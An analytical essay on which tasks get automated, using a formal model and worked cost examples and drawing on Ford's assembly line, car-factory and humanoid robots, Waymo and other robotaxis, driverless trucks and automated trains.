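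Automation may take a very long time. Below the threshold, with a fixed amount of capital and no sharing of data between tasks, the proportion of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in line with *t*^(−*η*/(1−*η*)), where *t* is time. If *η* is 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so the proportion halves only when *t* becomes 16 times as large. If the proportion is already following this pattern in year 10, it will take until about year 160 to halve. In the model, if firms can instead keep investing in more machines, growth becomes explosive and automation is complete within a finite time.

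These are proofs about the model, and they depend on strong assumptions. In the model, data never go out of date, every firm can use every other firm's data for free, and machines can keep improving without limit. Companies also don't have to pay anyone to record or label the work, although Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies now hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to do this for tasks that AI can't yet perform. The researchers expect this need to fade as AI gets better at learning from ordinary work.

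For premise 3, the model's most important assumption is that every worker is equally good at every task. With no specialists or scarce skills, the model can't show that tasks with many capable workers are automated more than tasks with few. It can show what happens when labour as a whole becomes more plentiful, which has conflicting effects on automation. More workers produce more and so generate more data, but they also lower wages relative to the cost of machines. Suppose *σ* is 1 and the number of workers doubles while the number of machines stays the same. Until firms reassign tasks, wages halve relative to the rental price of a machine, and a machine has to be twice as productive to take over the next task. The data effect is therefore a reason to expect more automation where workers are plentiful, while the wage effect is a version of premise 3.

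A large workforce gives developers more data only if someone records the work and is willing to share the records. Millions of people clean houses, but hardly anyone records how they do it.

### When scarcity matters more than size

The formula from the worked example shows how the two considerations fit together. On the same assumptions about repairs and errors, the total gain from automating a task is:

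*N*(*ph* − *c* − *v*) − *F*

A shortage of workers raises *h*, the price of having a person do the work, and a large market raises *N*, the number of results. Records of past work can raise *p*, the share of acceptable results, or lower *F*, the cost of building the system. The table applies the earlier figures ($1 million to build, $3.50 to run and check each result, and 90% of results acceptable) to three tasks.

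| | Scarce skill, small market | Common skill, large market | Very common skill, huge market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human price per result | $60 | $6 | $2 |
| Number of results | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Saving per result before fixed cost | $50.50 | $1.90 | −$1.70 |
| Total gain | −$495,000 | $900,000 | −$171 million |

The $6 task is a better candidate for automation than the $60 task because its market is larger. The $60 task requires a scarce skill, but there isn't enough of that work to pay for the system. A large market wouldn't make the $2 task worth automating, because this machine can't do it profitably at any volume.

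The order changes if someone else has already paid to build the system and sells it cheaply. A buyer who needs 10,000 of the $60 results can then save up to $505,000, less the price of the system. Scarcity of workers therefore matters most to firms deciding whether to adopt an existing machine, as California's tomato growers were. Market size matters more to a company deciding which machine to develop, especially if it has to spend heavily before it can sell anything.

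The historical cases fit this distinction, though there are only a few. The flood affected a small region, and landowners there adopted machines that other people had developed. The two studies that found new inventions looked at factory labour across many countries, where workers had become scarcer or more expensive but the market for machines was still very large. The most promising tasks for a developer may be those that many customers need done and too few people are available to do. Nursing an ageing population is one example, though much of the work is still very hard for machines.

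When tasks have similar markets and similar human prices, data can decide which one is automated. But a developer can buy data that ordinary work doesn't provide. Suppose it needs 10,000 hours of demonstrations from experts who charge $200 an hour. That would cost $2 million, which is too much for the small market in the table but only $2 per result in a market of a million results. If each result costs $60 when people produce it, the lack of existing records is a minor obstacle.

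## The assembly line

A firm that can't find enough skilled workers may be able to change the work so that it needs less skill. In *My Life and Work* (1922), Henry Ford recalls that he first tried to hire machinists for his car factory in Detroit, but he could not find enough as production grew and came to think he didn't need them. His company divided the work into small, repetitive steps that almost anyone could learn. These steps were also much easier for machines, so the change lowered machine difficulty and raised human competition.

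### How Ford divided the work

Craftsmen built Ford's first cars. The company bought its parts from outside machine shops, and the parts varied so much that workers had to shape them to fit, as Raff and Summers explain in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1986). In 1910 about two-thirds of the workforce were foremen or skilled mechanics.

Ford began by removing variety, deciding in 1908 to make only the Model T, with parts precise enough to fit together without filing. His managers then divided up the assembly work. One worker used to build a whole flywheel magneto, which supplied the current for the engine's spark, in about 20 minutes. In April 1913 the company split this job into 29 operations along a moving line, and the time fell to 13 minutes and 10 seconds.

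The line also fixed where and when each part arrived. Raising it by eight inches cut the time to assemble a magneto to seven minutes. Engineers then tried different speeds, found 60 inches a minute too fast and 18 too slow, and settled on 44. By then assembly took five minutes.

Ford gives similar figures for other parts of the car. They count the labour of everyone who worked on each item.

| | Before the moving line | First version | Later version |
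|---|---|---|---|
| Magneto | 20 min | 13 min 10 s | 5 min |
| Chassis | 12 h 28 min | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Engine | 9 h 54 min | 5 h 56 min | no figure |

In the first chassis trial, a rope and windlass dragged the chassis along a 250-foot path while six assemblers walked beside it and picked up parts from piles. By April 1914, three lines could turn out more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours, according to The Henry Ford's museum record *Ford Model T Chassis on Assembly Line at the Highland Park Plant*. At 93 minutes of labor each, 1,200 chassis would take about 230 people one eight-hour shift, compared with about 1,870 people using the old method.

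Some of the gains came without a moving line. A foreman timed the men who joined pistons to their rods and found that they spent four hours of a nine-hour day walking. He split the job into three parts and put a slide on the bench to carry the pieces along. Output per worker rose from about 19 assemblies an hour to 46. Ford's account implies a far larger gain, apparently because it gives one man's daily output as that of all 28 men.

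Raff and Summers point out that most of Ford's production workers were still not on an assembly line in late 1913. They attribute mass production more to standard parts and single-purpose tools than to the assembly line.

### Machines and people on the divided work

A step was much easier to mechanize once it consisted of one movement on identical parts. Two men used to dip each rear axle in enamel by hand. Later one man hung the axles on a moving chain, and a machine painted them and sent them to the drying oven in a 13-second cycle. Twelve men with pneumatic hammers used to rivet the arms to the crankcase. One man with an automatic press later did five times as much in a day, a 60-fold increase in output per worker. Only about a tenth of the factory's tools were special designs. The rest were ordinary machines that Ford's engineers had adjusted to one job, which suggests that much of the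 progress came from changing the work.

Machines still could not do some very simple steps. Ford kept 15 to 20 people screwing nuts onto small bolts, which he thought had to be done by hand. Patients in the company's hospital did this sitting up in bed, and were about 20% more productive than the workers in the shop. Dividing the work had removed the need for judgement, but these steps still required dexterity, which is the kind of difficulty that Moravec's paradox describes.

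Nearly anyone could now do most of the jobs. Ford published figures on how long people took to become proficient:

| Training needed | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 43% |
| One day to one week | 36% |
| One to two weeks | 6% |
| One month to one year | 14% |
| One to six years | 1% |

A Yale engineering student who worked at Ford for a summer reported that most jobs took only five to ten minutes to master. Ford classified 7,882 kinds of job and concluded that more than half could be done by workers without full physical capacity. Work such as toolmaking required the longest training, and skilled workers now made the equipment that allowed unskilled workers to build cars.

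The redesign therefore helped people as well as machines. At a constant hourly wage, the labour cost of a chassis fell by 88%, so a machine that replaced the assemblers would have had to cost about an eighth as much per chassis as before to break even. Dividing a task leads to automation only if it reduces the machine's cost by more than it reduces the cost of human labour. It did so for riveting but not for putting nuts on bolts, which people continued to do.

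### Where the line belongs on the grid

On one reading, dividing the work moved it from the bottom left cell of the grid (hard for machines, few capable people) to the top right (easy for machines, many capable people), and machines replaced workers wherever the machines were cheap enough. Human competition didn't protect the jobs, though it limited how much a machine could save on each part. On this reading, a company choosing what to automate should look for steps that are very easy for a machine and repeated often enough to cover the fixed cost.

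A defender of the argument could reply that hardly anyone can make the same precise movement at line speed for a whole shift, day after day. On this view, the work belongs in the top left cell, because many people are available to do it but few can meet the required standard. A company should therefore test people over a full shift before deciding how much competition a machine faces.

Ford's labour problems give this reply some support. In 1913 the company hired 50,448 men to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover of 370%. On a typical day a tenth of the workers were absent, so 1,300 or 1,400 people were doing jobs that were new to them. In January 1914 Ford introduced a minimum wage of five dollars a day, which doubled most workers' pay. Raff and Summers conclude that Ford was probably trying to solve problems like these.

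But they also find almost no evidence that Ford had trouble filling vacancies. The queue outside the factory was long enough to attract tourists, and the jobs were so simple that replacing a worker was probably cheap. Plenty of people could do the work, but Ford had to pay more for those who would turn up every day and keep up the pace.

The reply can also become circular. Whenever a machine succeeds, defenders of the reply can raise the required standard until people no longer meet it, then say that human competition was weak. To avoid this, a company has to set the standard first, by finding out which results its customers reject or will pay more for. People welded car bodies by hand for decades, and customers bought the cars, so the first reading better explains why carmakers could replace welders with robots. The second helps explain why people have not won the work back, since carmakers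 now expect a consistency that hand welders would struggle to match.

### How automation spreads to neighbouring tasks

Later evidence suggests that the pace of a line matters as well as the simplicity of each step. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, analysed 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. The job feature that best predicted the reported level of automation was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of the work. The 25 best predictors together accounted for about 55% of the variation in automation.

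Pay, employment and earlier ratings of vulnerability to automation accounted for only about 15%, and added little beyond the other features. This is some evidence against premise 3, because pay should reflect how scarce the workers are. But the strongest predictor, whether a job's pace depends on equipment, partly reflects past automation, because such jobs already use machines. The reports also mostly predate modern language models, and Hanson concedes in *Automation*, a blog post about the study, that the experts' standards may have drifted over the 20 years.

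The best predictors stayed much the same throughout, while the jobs became more suitable for automation by about a third of a standard deviation. *Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson, 2019) suggests that this happened because automating one task makes the tasks around it easier to automate. Hanson compares the process to settlers clearing land. A farm is worth little in the wilderness but much more near other farms, where there are customers and suppliers, so settlement can keep spreading even if farming methods don't improve.

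Suppose a worker drops finished brackets into a bin. A robot that takes over the next step needs a camera to find each bracket and work out which way up it is. If a machine makes the brackets and always puts them down in the same position, the robot can pick them up without a camera. Automating the first step has made the next one cheaper to automate. Hanson expects a similar effect when automation puts information into a standard form or makes a workplace calmer and more predictable. In the chains of AI steps that Demirer and colleagues studied, the saving came instead from checking several steps at once.

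Hanson offers this as an explanation of his results, but the study did not test it directly. It does fit Ford's factory, where someone suggested carrying castings from the foundry to the machine shop on an overhead conveyor. The conveyor saved the labor of 70 men in the transport department and delivered the castings to the next machines in a steady flow.

### Welding, painting and final assembly

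Automation does not always spread to neighbouring tasks. In car factories, it falls sharply after the paint shop. Womack, Jones and Roos published a survey of the world's car plants in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990). In Japan, machines did about 86% of the welding steps and 55% of the painting steps, but less than 2% of final assembly, when workers fit the seats, wiring, trim and other parts. In American carmakers' North American plants, the figures were 76%, 34% and about 1%.

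These shares are old, but final assembly still depends heavily on people. *Anwendung von Causal-Discovery-Algorithmen zur Root-Cause-Analyse in der Fahrzeugmontage* (2024), a German paper on tracing assembly faults, treats everything from the arrival of the painted body to the handover of the finished car as manual work.

A welding robot works on stiff metal clamped in a known position, but a wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car, bends differently each time someone picks it up. *A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Vision Applications* (2023) describes fitting harnesses into cars as fully manual. Some harnesses weigh about 40 kilograms, and the lifting, pressing and reaching injure workers' muscles and joints. People also do the job inconsistently. These are good reasons to automate the work, but *Overview of Computer Vision Techniques in Robotized Wire Harness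 Assembly* (2023) finds that vision systems are still less robust than people.

Variety has also returned since the Model T. The Chinese robot maker Galaxy General says in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that two carmakers may order battery packs of the same specification but with the labels in different places. Adapting a conventional line can take so long that the model changes before the investment has paid off. A $2 million refit adds $4 to the cost of each car if it serves 500,000 cars, but $40 if the model changes after 50,000.

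Lu Peng, who directs final assembly technology at the carmaker FAW, adds that ordinary industrial robots follow fixed paths and sense little of their surroundings, so they have to work behind barriers or slow down near people. Many people work in final assembly, so leaving some tasks to them makes the neighbouring ones harder to automate.

The number of factory robots is still growing quickly. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and now have 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China accounted for 59% of the new robots. The Chinese car industry installed a record 78,900, up 38%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). American carmakers installed about 13,500, more than a third of the US total, according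 to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

South Korea has the most robots relative to its workforce, with 1,066 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 469 in Germany and a world average of 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). The federation calls the world average a new peak, but it reported 177 a year earlier, so it has probably changed its method or revised its data. Car factories are much more automated than most. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that Japan's car industry had 1,531 robots per 10,000 employees. People still outnumbered robots there by more than six to one. These figures don't measure the share of tasks that robots do, because one robot may do the work of several people.

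### General Motors and Tesla

Two carmakers tried to automate much more than their rivals and ran into trouble. General Motors had put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, and in the 1980s it spent tens of billions of dollars on new factories and equipment. Its chairman, Roger Smith, hoped technology would help the company catch up with Japanese carmakers. At the new Detroit-Hamtramck plant, robots became notorious for spraying paint on each other instead of the cars.

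Over the same period, GM and Toyota jointly ran a plant in Fremont, California, with fairly ordinary equipment and many workers rehired from a GM factory that had closed on the same site. Toyota's managers reorganised the work, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that by 1987 the plant needed about 19 hours of labour per car, compared with 31 at a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts. The comparison leaves out GM's most automated plants, but it shows how much the company could gain without new robots.

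Tesla later bought the Fremont factory and planned to build its Model 3 there with very little human labour. It aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but was making only about 2,000 in March 2018. In April, its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake and wrote, "Humans are underrated." Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors and reached its target in the last week of June, with help from a simpler assembly line in a large tent.

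One of Tesla's robots had to place a fluffy mat on each battery pack. It had trouble picking up the mats, and Tesla spent time and money on the problem before testing whether the mats reduced noise. They made no noticeable difference, so Tesla dropped them. Ford's method of simplifying the work before building the machine would have avoided most of that expense.

Both companies misjudged machine difficulty more than human competition. They chose tasks that machines could do in principle, then found out how hard it was to do them reliably at full speed. GM was also partly too early, since robots now paint cars routinely.

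### Humanoid robots in car plants

Several carmakers are now trying to automate work without rearranging the factory. A humanoid robot can in theory use the same aisles, shelves and tools as the workers. Its maker can also spread the development cost over many tasks, whereas Ford's axle-painting machine could only paint axles.

In practice the robots mostly move parts. *全球车企竞相拥抱人形机器人 大规模应用仍存现实瓶颈* (2026), a Chinese article from 新华报业网 that draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes a humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, that takes a part from a box, turns, puts it on a cart and pulls the cart across the floor. The logistics manager says the robots are still slower than people but improving quickly. Mercedes-Benz is testing humanoids in Berlin, and Renault plans to deploy 350 for repetitive work. In late November, Interia's *Mają ręce, nie męczą się i uczą od ludzi*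 showed a trainer at Volvo using virtual-reality goggles to teach a humanoid.

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also makes cars, is trying to automate the job that Ford left to human fingers. Gasgoo reports that its humanoid robots succeed 98% of the time at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, compared with 99% for people. If the station handles one car a minute, a robot would fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift and a person about five. The robots succeed 90% of the time at sorting console covers and folding boxes, so at the same pace they would fail 48 times a shift.

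Wan Xin, an executive at the factory-robot company UQI, considers assembly, picking and inspection the hardest jobs to fill in Chinese car plants because they involve a lot of bending, standing and repetition. If he is right, robots face less competition from people for these jobs than the short training suggests. Wan, whose company would benefit from the demand, expects China's car industry to need at least 750,000 humanoids within three to five years, more than the total number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025.

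Humanoids also compete with other machines. GM is developing robots with arms and hands but no legs, because its product chief, Sterling Anderson, thinks wheels may be much more useful in a factory. At Hyundai's plant in Georgia, automated carriers have replaced most of the forklifts, and flat, wheeled robots slide under finished cars and take them to be tested. Armstrong, an MIT researcher, says a basic job such as sorting parts can usually be done by a simpler and cheaper kind of automation.

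## Driving

A robotaxi has to share public roads with cyclists, children and other drivers, whereas a factory can clamp a part in place and keep people out of a robot's way. The robotaxi also competes with almost every adult who owns a car. By this argument, driving should be among the worst targets for automation. Companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on it anyway, and Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week.

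### The supply of drivers

The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 400,000 taxi drivers, 500,000 bus drivers, 1.7 million delivery drivers and 2.2 million heavy truck drivers, so nearly 50 people hold a licence for each one who drives for a living. Pay reflects this large supply of potential drivers. A typical taxi driver earns roughly $35,000 a year. Heavy truck drivers earn about $57,000, but they need a special licence and often spend nights away from home.

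Most driving is unpaid. Commuters who drive themselves to work pay nobody a wage, so a machine that takes over the driving saves them only the value of their time.

Some people can't drive, including children, blind people and many people with epilepsy. A machine has less competition for these passengers, although most could call a taxi. Waymo offers accounts to teenagers aged 13 to 17 in Phoenix and Nashville, and one Nashville mother told Waymo that she no longer had to rearrange her plans to pick up her son.

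### The safety standard that people set

Human drivers have few crashes per mile, but they drive so many miles that the total is large. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, gives American rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, or about 13,000 per licensed driver. At these rates, an average driver would go about 40 years between reported crashes, and there would be one death for about every 7,000 years of driving.

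The national average for human drivers includes some very bad driving. Drunk drivers were involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distracted drivers in 10% and tired drivers in 2.5%. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, experienced taxi driver should therefore want the robotaxi to be safer than the national average.

Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to prove that they meet this standard. Suppose a fleet has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in each mile. It gets through *n* miles without one with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that its rate is no worse than people's, the fleet has to drive so far that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a death. This gives:

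*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

With *F* at 1.09 per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles. By the same reasoning, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

Other questions need much more driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results in miles, all at 95% confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
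|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that before selling rides, developers could not prove by test-driving alone that their cars would kill fewer people than human drivers.

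Their figures depend heavily on how much better the machine is, because a large difference takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. If the improvement is 5% instead of 20%, the miles required rise from 11 billion to 215 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also criticises RAND, Volvo and the driving-technology company Mobileye for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes to count. But a better distribution doesn't solve the basic problem that deaths are rare.

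### From a demonstration to a service

Engineers built self-driving vehicles long before anyone could sell them. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that Carnegie Mellon University had demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. He thought a product was very close, but it took many more years.

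Karpathy attributes the delay to what he calls a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He thinks each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration needs only the first nine, so it may come after a small fraction of the total work. He estimates that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

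By RAND's figures, people drive 99.9999989% of miles without a death, which is almost eight nines. At two or three nines every five years, a developer starting from nothing would need 13 to 20 years to match human drivers. The estimate is very rough, since Karpathy didn't define what his nines measured, but it explains why a perfect drive could be poor evidence that a product was near.

The gap is widest where mistakes do serious harm. Karpathy expects a similar gap in software that holds people's private data, but not in programs written for fun. Patel suggested that other kinds of AI might be quicker to deploy, because self-driving engineers spent years on basic perception and common sense that general models now provide. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models provide without further work.

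### Waymo's service in 2026

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Fortune journalist Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the company was operating in 15 American cities by late October 2026. It had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

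California publishes the most detailed figures. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

Waymo's cars also drove many more miles without passengers. Between July and September they drove 33.3 million miles in California, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that the company was preparing to serve new areas. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, but a robotaxi company that adds cars too quickly pays for extra driving without passengers.

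People still help the cars remotely. Karpathy, who acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo, suspected that they help a great deal and said that companies may have moved the driver out of sight instead of removing the job. In California, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides. If each stop took one person ten minutes, an average of about 12 people would have been helping at any moment. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles in September, as relayed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

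The real number of staff must be higher, because demand has peaks and the count may not include every kind of remote contact. Other employees clean, charge and recover the cars. Even so, on these figures, remote help appears to replace only a small part of the labour of driving. The rate per mile did not fall between the two quarters, so the need for remote help will probably grow with the fleet until the software improves.

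### Comparing Waymo's crashes with people's

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles up to December 2025. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by then.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |
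| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |

By June 2026 the distance had reached 270 million miles, and Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and, as before, 82% fewer with any injury.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo uses the reports it must file under federal rules for its own cars, and police records from the same counties for human drivers. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments matter because crash rates vary so much by place. Human drivers have 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.98 in Phoenix.

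Police never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of crashes with injuries and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.65, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. A stricter comparison would exclude drunk drivers, who account for 41% of fatal crashes. If excluding them also cut the human rate of serious crashes by 41%, Waymo's rate would still be roughly 85% lower.

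The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 44% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which account for nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. An automated car can avoid running a red light, but it can do less to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although other researchers can check it against the public crash reports. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review but that analysts still see limits, such as the cars' use of only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on those roads, but they provide little evidence about safety on a snowy mountain road. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's total mileage was close to RAND's minimum of 275 million miles, but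 that minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in a few fatal crashes, including some that other drivers caused.

Deployment will settle the question faster than testing could, but passengers will have to ride in the cars before that proof exists. The California figures imply that each car drives about 170 miles a day, or 63,000 a year. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 would cover about 1.26 billion miles a year and reach 11 billion in nine years.

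### Higher standards for machines than for people

Regulators license a teenager after a written test and a short drive, without requiring millions of miles of evidence. A machine would probably pass the same tests easily. Regulators could reasonably require more of it, because each new human driver is a separate risk, while a dangerous fault in a fleet's shared software would be in thousands of cars at once.

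A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed that regulators treat robotaxis and human drivers differently. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and fled. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, but no regulator considered taking other human drivers off the road. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

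A very safe company could still be responsible for many deaths. More than 42,000 people died on American roads in 2022. If one company did half of the country's driving and was ten times as safe as people, its cars would still be in crashes that killed about 2,100 people a year. At $10 million per death, it would owe $21 billion a year, or 1.4 cents for each of the 1.5 trillion miles it drove.

Compensation is therefore less of a threat to the business than a suspension that stops all the cars at once, a risk that taxi firms with human drivers rarely face. Waymo itself kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, and Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause.

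### What a mile costs with and without a driver

Waymo doesn't publish its cost per mile, so the figures below are rough estimates. One set of assumptions is that a human driver costs $25 an hour, averages 15 miles an hour over a shift, and has a passenger for 60% of the distance. The other is that a $120,000 robotaxi lasts 300,000 miles and each remote stop costs $5. The other running costs are guesses.

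| Cost per mile | Human driver | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | $1.67 | none |
| Remote help | none | $0.02 |
| Vehicle | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Energy, insurance, cleaning, repairs and depots | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Total per mile driven | $2.27 | $1.22 |
| Share of miles with a passenger | 60% | 52% |
| Total per passenger mile | $3.78 | $2.35 |

On these assumptions, the robotaxi saves $1.43 per passenger mile. That saving would disappear if the robotaxi's total cost reached $1.97 for each mile it drives, which could happen if the cars wear out early or need more attention than expected. Empty miles also affect the cost per passenger mile, which would be $2.07 instead of $2.35 with the previous quarter's share of empty miles.

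The robotaxi competes much less well with the millions of people who drive themselves, unpaid, than with taxi drivers. Suppose running a private car costs 70 cents a mile and its owner averages 30 miles an hour. Even if the robotaxi's fare only covers its costs, taking it is worthwhile only if the owner values an hour free from driving at about $50 or more.

Passengers have been willing to pay extra for a ride without a driver. In spring 2025 Obi, a fare-comparison company, found that Waymo's rides in San Francisco cost an average of $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Some riders may have wanted privacy or a predictable driving style, which would mean they didn't consider a human driver a full substitute. Others may just have been curious. A premium that depends on novelty or a shortage of robotaxis won't last through a fivefold increase in the fleet.

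### Slow and costly, or unprofitable

The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the technology. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. California has nearly 60% of Waymo's cars, so the whole fleet probably drove about 57 million miles in the quarter. If Waymo accounted for the entire loss, it lost about $36 per mile.

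A company can lose this much even if its fares cover the cost of each ride, because most of the money may go on research and preparing new cities, which are fixed costs. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026. If 20,000 cars each saved $1.43 per passenger mile, and Waymo kept the entire saving, it would make about $940 million a year and take 17 years to recover the $16 billion. With 200,000 cars, which would still do only about 0.4% of American driving, it would take less than two years. This calculation somewhat overstates the recovery time by including money for cars that the table has already counted, but it also leaves out what Waymo spent before 2026.

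Lenders appear to see considerable risk in Waymo. The company borrowed another $5 billion in October, reportedly at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate (Dina 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). Those 5.25 points alone cost about $260 million a year, or 21 cents a mile for a fleet of 20,000 vehicles.

The long wait for a return also adds to the cost. Google, Alphabet's main business, began testing autonomous cars in 2009. An investor who wanted a return of 10% a year would need about $5 back in 2026 for each dollar spent then. To judge whether driving was a good target for the industry as a whole, the total must also include spending by companies that gave up, such as Cruise.

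Waymo has already spent the earlier money, so it now only has to decide whether further spending will pay off. Karpathy said in 2025 that its cars were not yet economical and that making them so would be "a slog". The 2026 accounts are consistent with that, but also with a business that has reached an expensive target and needs a much larger fleet to recover the cost. The grid's prediction that driving would be slow and costly to automate was correct, but nobody can yet tell from Waymo's results whether automated driving will be unprofitable.

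### Tesla, China and driverless trucks

Tesla is trying to make self-driving cars cheaper by relying mainly on cameras, while Waymo's cars also carry laser sensors and radar. Karpathy considers Tesla's approach easier to scale, though he used to run it. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started offering some rides without one in January 2026. A cheaper car helps only if it also meets the safety standard, and Tesla must still pay a wage when an employee rides along to monitor the car.

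Chinese robotaxi companies compete against cheaper human drivers, so premise 3 suggests they would find it harder to make money. Baidu's robotaxi service was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, close to Waymo's scale at the time. Baidu had said its latest model cost less than $30,000. Pony.ai, a rival, reported in November 2025 that its newest cars were covering their own costs in Guangzhou. Each averaged 23 rides and 299 yuan (about $42) a day, or less than $2 a ride.

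Pony.ai's claim covers the cars and their operation but not its research spending. If the claim is accurate, a cheap enough machine can compete even where drivers earn very little.

Trucks offer a larger saving on each trip. Running an American truck cost $2.27 a mile in 2023, including about 97 cents for the driver's pay and benefits, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. Federal rules also limit a driver to 11 hours of driving before a ten-hour rest, so a driverless truck could run for far more of the day. Motorways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but a loaded truck needs a long distance to stop, and its driver often does other work, such as checking the load and dealing with breakdowns.

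In spring 2025, the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora maintained that the truck didn't need one. A developer may therefore depend on the consent of other firms even after it considers the technology ready.

### Why most trains still have drivers

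Trains should be a much better target for automation than cars. They can't leave the track, signals keep them apart, and on many lines fences or tunnels keep people away. Train drivers also need long training, and the United States has only tens of thousands of them. Train driving is therefore in the top left cell of the grid, yet people still drive most trains.

Engineers were experimenting with automated trains by 1962, and Dallas-Fort Worth Airport ran a driverless passenger system from 1974 to 2005. In 2018 the computer scientist Jesse Dunietz wrote in the science magazine Undark that more than 70 metro lines in 40 cities were fully automated. Remote staff still supervised the trains on these lines.

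One explanation is that a train driver costs very little per passenger. If a driver costs $100 an hour and carries 500 people on an hour-long journey, each passenger pays 20 cents for the driver. A taxi driver who costs $25 an hour and completes two rides in that time adds $12.50 to the price of each ride.

The difference is just as large in freight. Dale Lewis, a former director at the railway company CSX, told Dunietz that a train can carry up to 300 truckloads across the United States with seven two-person crews, or 14 shifts of work. If a truck driver needs five days for the same journey, 300 trucks require 1,500 shifts. Lewis questioned what would be gained by removing the last two people from the train.

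The exception that Dunietz describes supports this explanation. The mining company Rio Tinto automated its freight trains in Australia because changing crews in the middle of the outback made drivers unusually expensive.

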